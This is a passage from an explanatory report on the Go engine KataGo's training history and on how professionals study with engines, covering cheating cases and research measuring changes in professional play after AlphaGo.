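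About 70 per cent of the new self-play games began from the problem, and the rest began from an empty board to preserve KataGo's skill at ordinary play. Only a sixth of the games on the problem began at its first move. The others started partway through earlier human solutions or lines that KataGo had preferred in the first days. Wu didn't give the program human judgements about which moves were best or who was winning. He set the komi in each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, with a little random variation, so that a single lost point could decide the result.

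KataGo kept switching between known human variations during the week. It rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution, an ugly-looking play called the guzumi, only in the last few days. It confirmed most of the surprising human tactics and found simpler refutations in some side variations. It also proposed three new moves in the main line, which changed its estimate from Black winning by three points to White winning by one or two. The estimate was uncertain partly because KataGo couldn't yet score games under Japanese rules.

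Michael Redmond, the professional who had reviewed Lee Sedol's wedge with DeepMind's engineers, did a preliminary analysis of the new variations, and early human study seemed to support them. Volunteers then continued the training. One of them, Friday9i, trained a larger network on the problem for close to a year, until February 2022. According to Wu's interviewer at Go Magic, the main line was by then 205 moves long and ended with White one point ahead. This result has still not been proved. Wu credits the later progress to these volunteers, who used the engine to try to refute their own ideas, and thinks that for a time people and engine together did slightly better than either alone.

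The experiment can't fully separate the two contributions. Nobody knows whether KataGo would have found the same moves if every game had begun from the problem's first position, and Jane Street's post lists this as an open question. People chose which positions KataGo should explore and left the evaluation to self-play. AlphaGo's training on human games was different because it treated the human move as the right answer.

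### Other positions from people

The flying dagger needed similar help, because a network has to judge the whole fight correctly before it can tell whether the first few moves are sound. After the run that ended in June 2020, KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* introduced versions with extra training on this joseki. Between 5 and 10 per cent of their data came from games that started from human and other outside positions. Some of these positions came with a hint, a possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. Unlike a starting position alone, a hint names a move, but KataGo still learns from self-play whether the move is good.

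According to the release notes, the extra training might make the new networks slightly weaker than the old ones in games between them, because the new networks had to learn shapes that rarely came up in those games. Wu hoped that they would do better against other opponents. A player who wants help with a difficult joseki may prefer such a network even if it loses more games against its predecessor.

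The trade-off was clearer in KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, released in 2023, which Wu trained for several months on 9-by-9 games that started from varied positions. The positions came from professional and amateur games, games between engines, and blind spots that people had identified. In some tests the network was up to 200 Elo points stronger on that board than the main networks, but its judgement on the full board became worse, and it seemed to have forgotten some important joseki.

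Hand-written positions have since become part of the main training as well. *Positional adversarial training* dates this to December 2022, when KataGo began training on groups that loop back on themselves, after researchers had used such groups to beat it.

### The volunteers' run

Wu's early runs used a few dozen processors. On 28 November 2020, the project opened training to volunteers, continuing from where the 2020 run had ended. As with Leela Zero, the volunteers' computers play the training games. They also play rating games between networks to find the strongest.

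By autumn 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, about 25 times as many as in the 2019 run. The fifteen largest contributors provided about 63 per cent of the games, and one of them, yaoge123, provided nearly a tenth of the total. Wu said this network of volunteers was the achievement he was proudest of.

Some of them also contributed ideas. A user called lionfenfen suggested giving the network a second version of its move-prediction task. If the search puts 60, 36, 3 and 1 per cent on four moves, the network can do well by predicting the top two and ignoring the others. The second version flattens these figures to about 30, 26, 14 and 11 per cent, so the third and fourth moves matter too. KataGo's method notes report that this greatly speeds up learning, even though the underlying data are the same.

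The notes also describe several improvements to the search:

- From late 2020, when the network has misjudged a local sequence in one part of the search, KataGo adjusts its evaluation of the same sequence elsewhere. This gained 30 to 60 Elo points.
- From 2021, the search gives less weight to evaluations that the network itself marks as uncertain, and it explores more widely when results vary a lot. Together these gained about 75 points over the previous release.
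- From 2023, a second set of move predictions favours moves that might lead to an unexpectedly good result. This gained roughly 40 to 90 points, depending on the settings.

These gains come from knowledge of search and training, and the same methods could in principle help with other games, but Go players' experience also contributed to some of the gains. Wu compares the optimistic predictions of 2023 with solving a Go problem, where a player has to check the toughest resistance even if the opponent would give way in a real game. The correction for repeated misjudgements identifies a sequence by the 5-by-5 pattern around the last move, which resembles the hand-made patterns of the engines before AlphaGo. KataGo uses the pattern only to detect sequences it has misjudged before, not to choose moves as those engines did.

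### A network that imitates people

In July 2024 the KataGo project released a network that, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, was trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. A user can ask for the likely move of, say, a 5-kyu player (kyu are the amateur ranks below dan, and lower numbers are stronger). According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, the network can also imitate professionals of a given year, as far back as 1800.

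KataGo's imitation network takes the player's rank as an input, as DeepMind's 2014 network did. AlphaGo used predictions of human moves to find strong moves, but KataGo's imitation network is meant to represent human play, including the mistakes. A good imitation network should give a beginner's typical blunder a high probability at a low rank and a much lower one at 9 dan, while the main network should give it almost none. The imitation network is separate from the main training run, so its human games do not teach the strongest engine how to play.

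The imitation network normally runs alongside a strength network, according to KataGo's release notes. It can supply human-like moves for a practice opponent, or direct analysis towards continuations that people would play. It can also help a teacher decide which mistakes to discuss. Two moves may each lose five points, but if a somewhat stronger player would probably have made the first mistake too and avoided the second, the second is more useful to review. The strength network estimates the points lost, and the imitation network estimates how likely players of each rank are to make the mistake.

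A model that predicts individual human moves well may still not be a convincing opponent over a whole game. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a player who estimated his own rank at about 18 to 20 kyu reported regularly beating versions set as high as 10 kyu. He wondered whether his settings were wrong, and one beginner's games are weak evidence. But small errors in imitation could add up, especially once they lead to positions that human players of that rank seldom reach.

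### Transformers in 2026

KataGo's strongest networks still used filters in the first half of 2026. The best came from a contributor called hzy, with support from the company ZhiziGo. The project released version 1.17.0 on 29 July, the same month as Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo. It was the first version to support transformers, the type of network that underlies large language models. Global pooling had given each point a summary of the whole board, whereas a transformer layer lets the network relate any two points directly, however far apart. KataGo's developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

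The volunteers' run followed in late August with version 1.18, and by mid-September the project had stopped accepting games from older versions. KataGo's site counted 62 contributors and 408,000 training games in one week after the switch, up from 30 contributors and about 133,000 games in one week between April and July. Study tools changed quickly too. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei announced significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The study program KaTrain now comes with KataGo 1.18.1.

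A transformer network leads the project's ratings, but these may be mildly inflated because they compare only KataGo networks with one another. The rating games also give each network the same number of simulations per move, which favours large, slow networks. In September the developers reported that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training, and they were testing fixes.

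## Studying with an engine, 2018 to 2026

Shin Jin-seo lost all five of his games against ELF OpenGo in 2018. He has since become the world's top-ranked player. He starts each morning at a computer with KataGo, the engine that South Korean professionals use most. He described this routine to Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review in early 2026, and *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) contains much the same text. KataGo marks its highest-rated move with a blue spot. Shin follows the spots, rearranges the stones and tries to work out what each move is for. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this.

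### A study session

A session often begins with a game the player has just lost. The engine evaluates the position after every move and plots the results as a graph. The player looks for a sudden drop and returns to the position before the move that caused it.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* in August 2026, considers it an unhealthy habit to look straight away at the blue spot that marks the engine's top move. He thinks someone who sees the answer first cannot form a question. A player can avoid the habit by choosing a few candidate moves and guessing who is ahead before turning on the engine's suggestions.

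The player next explores variations. For each candidate move, the engine shows a predicted continuation, which the player can follow or depart from. Departing from it is often more useful, because the continuation shows good play by both sides and may leave out the reply that the player feared during the game. If the player enters that reply, the engine shows how to answer it.

Finding out why a move works takes more effort, because the engine doesn't provide reasons. Morse starts with a theory, for instance that a certain way of playing should gain half a point, and enters the moves. If the engine evaluates them as losing three points instead, he looks for the reason, revises the theory and tries again. A player can also narrow down the reason by changing the position and seeing how the evaluation changes. For example, if adding a stone in the path of a possible ladder makes the evaluation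 of a joseki drop sharply, the joseki depends on that ladder.

KataGo is well suited to such tests because it reports a lead in points, and Morse thinks this made it more useful for study than any earlier engine. Nobody can calculate a win rate in their head, but players can estimate the score by adding up the territory each side is sure of and judging what the unsettled areas may still be worth. Suppose Black is 30 points behind in settled territory, after komi, and has a large wall facing open space. A player who thinks the wall is worth 25 points will conclude that Black is losing by five. If KataGo shows Black five points ahead, the player has undervalued the wall by about ten points, provided the count was right. From a win rate alone, the player would have learned that the judgement was wrong but not by how many points.

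Players disagree about how much of this work is memorisation. According to Griffin, professionals memorise the efficient openings that engines recommend, and Ke Jie said in 2021 that watching the same moves over and over was painful. Morse, who admits he doesn't know top professionals' habits well, believes long sequences matter less than they did before engines. In the past, anyone who wanted to play the great avalanche against a professional had to know all its traps. He thinks it now matters more to understand how an engine approaches an opening, because a player can break off almost any joseki when a move elsewhere becomes more valuable. The flying dagger is one of the exceptions players still have to learn by heart.

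Players who prepare openings may also play moves other than the engine's first choice. In comments on antti's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* (2020), KataGo's author, David Wu, noted that engines often dismiss opening moves that turn out to be only one or two percentage points worse when someone plays them. A player who has studied such a move more thoroughly than the opponent may gain more from that preparation than the move loses. Wu's example was the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who deliberately plays slightly inferior openings to avoid positions that people can memorise.

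Shin doesn't accept every move KataGo suggests. Morse recalls commentaries for the Korean channel Baduk TV in which Shin pointed out KataGo's recommended move, called it an error and gave the move he believed was correct. Shin is strong enough for this to be a reasonable judgement, but an amateur who disagrees with KataGo is far more likely to be wrong.

### Study groups, teachers and national teams

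In a study group, one player proposes a move and the others criticize it, so everyone hears the objections and has to answer them. The whole group can still be wrong. An engine evaluates positions better than any member of the group and is available at any hour, but it does not explain its evaluations. Professionals can combine the two, like the group that compared a line from AlphaGo Teach with the old joseki.

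Live-in apprenticeship was in decline well before professionals could learn anything from engines. Lee Hajin, the professional who lost to Leela Zero in 2018, had grown up in her teacher's house with other pupils, and in a 2020 essay she contrasted that life with study at a computer. In a reply, the Go teacher antti points out that the system had fallen out of fashion by the 2000s and suggests smaller families, more day care and stricter child welfare laws as possible reasons.

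Lee Hajin also reported that demand for professionals' teaching games and private lessons had plummeted. antti finds this believable, especially in Asia, and thinks some teachers may now struggle to make a living. Neither gives figures, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for teaching. antti regrets the decline because a teacher can explain why a move is better and teach the general idea that prevents similar mistakes. His teacher compared learning moves directly from an engine to memorising joseki.

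National teams kept their coaches but came to rely on engines for training. China's team has trained since 2018 with Fine Art, an engine that the technology company Tencent has not released. In 2020, Wu counted Fine Art among the few engines stronger than KataGo. Chinese professionals may therefore have trained with a stronger engine than the public could download, but a South Korean still became the world's best player.

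Fine Art also plays in public on the Fox server, where any professional can challenge it with a two-stone handicap and one minute per move. Morse estimates that it wins about 90 per cent of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. The games are casual, but they give professionals regular practice against an opponent stronger than anyone in their study groups. Match preparation has changed too. Lee Sedol told a conference in September 2026 that players used to spend the day before a match resting or looking through game records. The Korean newspaper Financial News reports that they now practise with engines until shortly before the game.

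In Taiwan, Chang-Shing Lee and colleagues tried to bring engines into the classroom, an idea they call "human-machine co-learning". Their 2018 work, which included the games in Banff, connected a Go engine to a robot and to equipment that records brain activity. They hoped that such a robot could one day assist the teacher by using these signals to give pupils helpful comments. The scores from Banff measure the engines' strength, but not whether anyone learned from them. To find that out, researchers would have to test pupils before and after a course with an engine and compare them with a class taught without one. The teaching competition that the group announced in 2019 came closer to addressing this question.

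### Who gained access

Anyone with a computer can now practise against an engine. Before engines, an ambitious player needed strong human opponents and teachers, most of whom lived in a few East Asian cities. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, told MIT Technology Review that this put women at a particular disadvantage, because training meant studying under the leading men and the most competitive games took place in male circles that were hard to enter.

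Kim Chae-young, one of the world's top female players, used to think the best men were invincible because she couldn't measure how strong they were. When she analysed their games with an engine, she saw that they made mistakes and that not all their moves were brilliant. "AI broke the psychological barrier," she says. Unlike players who had no teacher, she learned the game from her father, a professional. She also says she needed time to abandon what she had learned, because the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong.

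Some results fit Nam's explanation. In 2022 Choi Jeong, then the top woman, became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman taking part. Griffin presents such results as a consequence of training with engines, but two players' successes can't establish that. Men had the same engines, so the gap would narrow only if women gained more from them. On Nam's account they should, because the people who had the fewest strong opponents should benefit most from a new one. Testing this would require comparing the ratings of many women and men before and after 2017, while allowing for changes in how many girls take up the game, and Griffin gives no such figures.

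For players outside East Asia, the evidence is mostly testimony. Morse, who began playing after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, says that someone with his questions would once have had to go to Asia and take stronger players' word for the answers, but he can now put them to KataGo at home. He adds that even South Korea has too few 9-dan professionals for everyone to consult. antti thinks engines make it possible for a player from outside Asia to become world champion someday, though as of 2026 the world's number one is still from South Korea.

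Amateurs gained the same tools but often don't know how to use them. According to Morse, players well below dan level are now far too confident that a move is right because KataGo agrees with it. When Morse was learning, he would finish a game with a guess about what had gone wrong and try something else next time. He thinks weaker players could ignore engines altogether and still enjoy the game. antti worries about laziness, because he sometimes feels the urge to check the engine's answer during his own training games instead of doing the hard work. One of his readers, a 3-kyu amateur, had noticed the same thing in his game reviews and was tempted to go back to studying without an engine for a while.

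### Engines give no reasons

Even the best players don't fully understand the engine moves they copy. Kim Chae-young's screen shows only a winning probability for each move. She says that learning from the engine is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. Nam thinks professionals can imitate engines but have not yet deduced the general principles behind the engines' moves. After 1933, by contrast, Go Seigen and Kitani could tell their colleagues what they were trying to do, though not everyone was convinced.

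The essayist Karlsson discusses research suggesting that Leela Zero helped professionals more than AlphaGo did because they could see some of its reasoning, in the variations it considered, as well as the move it chose. Karlsson has doubts about this explanation. A variation can show how a move loses a group, but most variations end in a position that is still unclear, and the engine assigns that position a value. The network calculates the value from millions of weights, and no one can read a principle of Go from them. Morse believes this kind of judgement is the engines' main advantage over people, more than their ability to read ahead. If he is right, variations reveal least about what engines do best.

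Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of the Go concepts in AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have so far learned only a small part of what they could from engines. Researchers are trying to extract more of that knowledge. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind found new chess concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles.

### Lee Sedol and what a professional is for

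Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) reported that he was due to play a farewell match in December against HanDol, a South Korean engine. He was to start the first game with a two-stone advantage, and he expected to lose it.

His later explanations are less about losing. Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* covers a March 2024 interview with Google Korea, in which he said he had learned Go as an art where two people think alone and then meet to create a masterpiece. Studying with an engine felt to him like looking at an answer sheet. He said he would learn the game again if he were born again, but might prefer to build engines rather than become a professional. That July, according to Asia Economy, he told the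 New York Times that people used to be in awe of originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared.

He explained his retirement most fully in August 2026, in the interview *A Go life shaken by AlphaGo* (Yeon, 2026). He had wanted to inspire people by advancing the technique of Go and showing other players a direction. Once professionals had to understand and follow engines, he no longer saw how he could do that. With a laugh, he calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He considers the match against AlphaGo an honour and would still accept it, but would prepare better.

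Lee Sedol has also praised engines. In *8 years later* (2024), written for Google's company blog, he said that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that he said at an event held by the AI startup Enhans in March 2026 that AI in Go teaching could make it easier for beginners to start. AI companies organised both occasions, so he may have chosen to stress the benefits. But the statements don't contradict his other remarks, because an engine can help pupils and still take away what he valued in his profession. In his memoir, he credits AlphaGo with moves that convention would have kept people from considering, but judges AI's effect on Go to be negative overall, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*.

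Other players see less of a loss. To antti, nothing essential has changed, because he always aimed for the highest level he could reach, and he thinks the same is true of most players who aren't near the top. This answers the 2019 complaint fairly well, since nearly all professionals already knew that someone was stronger than they were and kept playing. It is a weaker answer to the 2026 complaint, because Lee Sedol was one of the few players whose inventions other professionals copied. A reader of antti's article asked why the art should suffer if new ideas come from a machine, when everyone would have admired a human who started to play like AlphaGo. Those who used to follow Go Seigen or Lee Sedol can indeed follow KataGo instead, but the players they followed have lost more.

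A former professional who helped organise the match in Seoul asked more generally, in the talk announced by the Santa Fe Institute, why anyone should spend a lifetime studying Go if AI can show the ultimate strategy. Shin's answer is that an engine gives him a reason to keep improving, and that he can tell a story through his games that only a human can tell. Spectators seem to support him. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that games between engines are not much fun to watch, because they are too complex to follow and contain too few mistakes to be exciting. Gu Li, a winner of eight world titles, says in Global Times' *AI improving the game Go, while ‘ruining’ it at the same time* (2023) that all professionals have to learn technique from AI, but that it can't replace much of what Go means to people.

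By September 2026 Lee Sedol was more hopeful about invention too. At the conference where he described how players now prepare, he said that a professional who understands even three out of ten engine moves can be a top player. He added that after years of study, players understand engines much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again. antti had predicted something like this in 2020, comparing professionals to ancient Greek mathematicians with a graphing calculator, who would be absorbed by it at first and then return to a more normal life. Morse also believes that top professionals no longer use most of what they learn from engines when they play against people. But Griffin's article, from the same year, describes players who still repeat the engine's openings, so the three men's impressions don't settle whether professionals have moved beyond copying engines.

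Lee Sedol says he would now need a handicap against Shin and compares the gap between them to that between heaven and earth. He attributes the gap to the enormous progress of AI. But Lee has been retired for almost seven years, and Shin might have surpassed him without AI.

### Cheating

A player who studies with an engine can also consult it during a game, especially online, where Morse says cheating is very common. According to antti, some students have used an engine in games they were paying their own teacher to play. He concludes that they can't have been trying to learn, and suggests that they wanted to impress the teacher or just enjoyed winning.

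South Korea had two serious cheating cases in 2020. In January, a competitor in a qualifying tournament for professionals filmed the board with a hidden camera while an accomplice in a nearby internet café entered the position into an engine. Lee Jung-yoon reports in *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment* a sentence of one year in prison with two years' probation, plus 120 hours of community service. In September, Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old 2-dan professional, beat Lee Yeong-ku (9 dan), a member of the national team, in an online tournament. People noticed that her moves closely matched an engine's, and the Korea Baduk Association asked specialists to examine the game. Lim reports in *'Genius Baduk Girl' Kim Eun-ji Suspended for 1 Year* that Kim admitted getting help from AI. The association banned her for a year, taking her age and confession into account.

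The association then introduced tougher penalties. Park (2020), in *Go player cheated using AI*, reports that cheats could now be banned for three years or permanently, and that the association could suspend a player for 30 days as an emergency measure. Under the rules of a 2022 national competition in China, cheats faced a one-year ban, and those on the national training team faced expulsion. That March the Chinese Weiqi Association banned Liu Ruizhi for a year for using an engine in the preliminaries, according to American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Go player gets one-year ban for using AI during national competition* (2022).

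The best-known accusation of cheating with AI remains unproven. In December 2022 Li Xuanhao of China beat Shin in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament with a first prize of $200,000. Li's teammate Yang Dingxin (9 dan) suggested on social media that Li had used AI. He challenged Li to 20 games and offered to retire if the public thought he had wronged Li. Yang's conditions included a room with all signals blocked and no toilet breaks, according to Ryu's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* Yang presented no clear evidence. The Chinese Weiqi Association investigated, found no sign of cheating and banned Yang for six months, except for the final of another tournament.

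Cheating can be hard to prove from the moves alone, because professionals who study with engines learn to play like them. Shin, for example, was nicknamed "Shintelligence" because so many of his moves matched those of engines. Study can also explain a sudden improvement.

Referees found a phone that Qin Siyue had hidden at the venue of the Chinese Weiqi Team Championship during a routine check in the ninth round of the women's group on 15 December 2024, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025). She had hidden it hours earlier and used it to run an engine during the game. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) adds that 73 per cent of her moves reportedly matched the engine's, and that her win rate had risen from 39 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024. The association banned her for eight years,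 revoked her rank and annulled her results.

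## Measured changes in professional play

Professionals disagree about what engines have taught them, and few can say how much better they now play. Researchers can measure the change more exactly from game records, because engines can evaluate old moves as easily as recent ones. Two groups have used engines to grade professionals' moves from before and after AlphaGo, and their three main studies all found that opening play improved. The cause is harder to establish, and a score that compares people with an engine doesn't easily show whether a player understands a move or has memorised it.

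### How the scores work

In a hypothetical game, the judging engine gives White a 52 per cent chance of winning if White plays the engine's first choice at move 22, but 50 per cent after the move White actually plays, a loss of two percentage points. One of the studies would record this loss as a Human-AI Gap of 2, another as a Decision Quality Index of 98, and the third as a Move Quality of −2.

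The studies differ more in how they combine the points lost on each move. Suppose nine of White's first 15 moves in this game match the engine's first choice, five lose two points each, and one loses 14. The average loss is 24/15, or 1.6 points per move, but the median is zero. The median shows the loss on a typical move and is less sensitive than the average to a single bad mistake.

### South Korean professionals before and after public engines

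Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.36 million moves that South Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. Their judge was Leela Zero. For each move they calculated

Human-AI Gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points and the median only 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes caused much of the loss.

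To check whether the gap is related to winning, the researchers compared winners and losers over the first 150 moves. Winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88. The difference is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The study's rank test implies that a randomly chosen winner's move is better than a randomly chosen loser's move only about 53 per cent of the time. Over a player's 75 moves, however, 0.45 points per move adds up to about 34 points. The check is also easier to pass than it looks, because the player who has lost less by move 150 is usually ahead in the engine's estimation, and players who are ahead that late usually win.

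Another check used the 2020 online game in which Kim Eun-ji cheated with an engine. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so the engine seems to have helped her mainly by preventing large mistakes.

The researchers then divided the games into three periods. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release in October 2017, but only in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, professionals lost as much as before. Shin and colleagues concluded that players learned little from seeing AlphaGo's moves and began to improve once an engine showed them variations and win rates. The essayist Karlsson doubted this explanation.

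Players doing compulsory military service when the engines came out served as a comparison group. They could enter at most one tournament a month, and had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. After October 2017, the other players' gap fell by 0.28 points relative to theirs. Between AlphaGo's match and that date, the difference was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Military service had made no measurable difference in 2015. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, take the comparison as evidence that AI drove the improvement.

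But the soldiers were also cut off from other professionals. Opening theory was changing slowly in 2015, so a player lost little by missing a year of discussion. By 2018, a year away meant missing the early 3-3 invasion and many other new ideas, whether or not a player's colleagues had learned them from their own engines. The comparison therefore shows that players improved through contact with the new theory, but not that they needed an engine.

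The contrast between AlphaGo's moves and Leela Zero's variations is also uncertain. Based on the study's standard errors, the effect was plausibly a gain of 0.09 to 0.46 points after October 2017, and anywhere from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.34 in the earlier period. Because these ranges overlap so much, professionals may have begun learning slowly in 2016 and then learned faster.

### Seven decades of openings

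Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, had KataGo judge 5.86 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game and scored each move as

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

In an analysis of each player's median score for each year, which allowed for differences between players, quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. By KataGo's standards, several generations of professionals had revised their opening theory without improving it much.

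The first ten moves may have been one small exception, as their quality seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good those openings were. This is speculative, though the dates fit Beheim's data, in which the variety of first moves was high in the early 1980s and then declined.

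The study also measured how early a game became new:

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the first move that makes the sequence unlike every earlier game

A game that first differs from all earlier recorded games at move 9 scores 51, and one that first differs at move 14 scores 46. The index tends to fall over time because every new game adds to the archive and makes originality harder, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo.

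The title of the study suggests that novelty improved the players' decisions. To test this, the researchers compared the first move in each game that departed from recorded games with all the other moves. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than the others. Afterwards, the new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which reduced the difference to about 0.10 points.

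This explains only a small part of the improvement, because each game has only one first new move. In a 60-move opening, the other 59 moves together gained about 35 points and the new move about one, roughly 3 per cent of the total. A new move might also lead to positions where later moves are better. The researchers leave open whether greater novelty caused the higher quality.

### Which professionals improved most

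Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which Strategic Management Journal published in 2025, examined differences between players. They took the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. A version of Leela Zero from May 2020 was the judge. Each player in a game received one score:

Move Quality = (1/15) × Σ (win rate after the player's move − win rate after the engine's move)

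The sum covers the player's 15 moves. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative.

The researchers set the turning point at February 2017, when the original Leela came out. Before then, the average score per move was −2.47 percentage points. Afterwards it was 0.76 points better, an improvement of about 31 per cent, which adds up to 11 percentage points of winning chances over 15 moves. The gain was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and later reached as much as 1.3.

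Nobody had recorded which professionals studied with engines, so the researchers compared groups that probably used engines more with groups that probably used them less. Some of the figures below come from the draft Choi and colleagues circulated in 2021.

| Group | Compared with | Extra improvement per move | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 27 | 27 and older | 0.20 to 0.27 points | 2025 |
| Under 20 | 30 and older | 0.30 points | 2021 draft |
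| In their twenties | 30 and older | 0.20 points | 2021 draft |
| China and South Korea | Japan | 0.23 to 0.32 points | 2021 draft |

The age difference is fairly convincing evidence that engines had an effect. Young and old players had similar scores before 2017, and the gap opened only after the engine's release. The gap probably understates the effect, since many older players used engines too.

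The comparison between countries is less convincing. The researchers assumed that Japanese players were less interested in engines, partly because AlphaGo's two big matches took place in South Korea and China. They also cited Google searches for "AlphaGo", which scored 100 in China, 97 in South Korea and 5 in Japan. But Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China, so the Chinese score is a poor measure of interest there. Players in the three countries had similar scores before 2017 and the Japanese did improve less afterwards, but differences in engine use may not be the reason.

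Professionals of all ranks improved, and lower-ranked ones improved the most. Choi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on chess, where computers had mainly helped weaker players and those with few chances to train. Those computers were still weaker than the best players, so the best players could learn less from them than Go professionals could later learn from Leela Zero.

The study also counted errors, meaning moves that lowered the win rate by at least ten points. In the 2021 draft, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game after the engine's release, and the worst mistake in a game was four to seven points smaller. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to these fewer and smaller mistakes. The cheating case was similar, in that the player's average improved much more than her median. But median scores also rose in the 2023 study, which shows that typical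 moves improved as well.

### Whether an engine is a fair judge

All three scores rise when a player's moves match those of the engine used to evaluate them. If the engine arbitrarily prefers one of two equally good moves, a player who adopts that preference gets a higher score without playing any better. The problem is most obvious when that engine is Leela Zero, because South Korea's national team trained with it.

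The 2023 study reduces this worry by using KataGo, which had a different network and trained on its own self-play games. A quirk of Leela Zero can't explain a rise that also appears when measured with KataGo. The two engines could still share biases because they learned by similar methods. For example, KataGo misjudged the hanezeki in Inoue's problem much as other engines did.

The average improvement of 0.76 points is also within the range that users of AlphaGo Teach dismissed as noise, rightly so for a single move. Random errors in an engine's estimates largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of moves, so they can't produce a lasting rise. However, an engine's consistent preference for one kind of move can bias the average no matter how large the sample is.

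The decline in errors is therefore better evidence than the change in average move quality. Two strong engines may disagree about a one-point difference, but rarely about a ten-point mistake. Choi and colleagues also found that players with better move quality won more often, so the measure is relevant to games between people.

Results between professionals can't show whether the whole profession has become stronger, because every win is someone else's loss. Measuring that would require players to face an unchanged engine with the same handicap every year, and none of the three studies includes such a test. Professionals very likely do play the opening better now, since two engines' evaluations both show improvement and large errors have declined, but the measured size of the gain depends on which engine evaluates the moves.

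### Time limits, online play and younger players

The rise might have causes other than engines, but the arrival of stronger newcomers can't account for the results of the three studies, because all three compare players with themselves over time. The same players could simply have matured, although young players also matured before 2017, when average quality hardly changed.

The improvement began years before the pandemic moved many tournaments online, so online play can't explain its start. Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019. Only the 2023 study covers the period when online cheating became a serious concern, and its scores had already risen by then.

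Time limits are harder to exclude as an explanation because the main comparisons do not adjust for them, and professionals would probably play better with more time to think. However, Choi and colleagues' study of corner patterns, *The dual edges of AI*, found that players spent less time on standard patterns after 2017 and more on the later part of the game. Longer thinking is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in opening moves.

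AlphaGo's published games remain a possible cause, as they were for the new corner patterns, because DeepMind released 50 of AlphaGo's self-play games after Leela came out but before Leela Zero did. Players also learned from one another, so a professional who never used Leela Zero could copy its moves from an opponent who had.

### Why the opening improved most

Professionals improved most in the opening, where their play was already closest to the engine's. In the South Korean data, the gap was small at the start, largest in the middle and smaller again towards the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game is harder because more stones affect one another, and that later moves become easier because there are fewer options. Measuring the gap by win rate also makes it smaller at the end, because win rates barely change once a game is nearly decided.

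Study helps more in the opening than later in the game because the same positions recur. A player who learns how to answer the early 3-3 invasion can use that answer in the next tournament. A fight at move 90 will hardly ever recur, so the player has to work out a more general lesson from it, which the engine doesn't provide.

Mistakes were also more likely to go undetected in traditional opening theory than in fighting, where a player who misreads loses a group and everyone can see why. A corner sequence might lower a player's chance of winning by only two percentage points. The player could still win, and nobody could measure such a loss before engines, so professionals could teach a slightly inferior joseki for decades.

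The unchanged gap in the middle game doesn't prove that professionals made no progress there, because the positions may have become harder. Cerioli and colleagues measured this difficulty in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, and calculate how strongly any two of them, i and j, depend on each other:

w(i,j) = F(d) × |average of Δi × Δj| × √(Ei × Ej) / 19

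- Δi is the change in KataGo's prediction of who will own the points around group i, or in area i, when the player to move puts a stone on a random empty point.
- F(d) is a factor that shrinks as the distance d between i and j grows.
- Ei and Ej are weights based on a group's liberties or an area's size.

The measure of the whole position, called strategic tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. It is high when many parts of the board are closely connected, so that one move can affect several of them.

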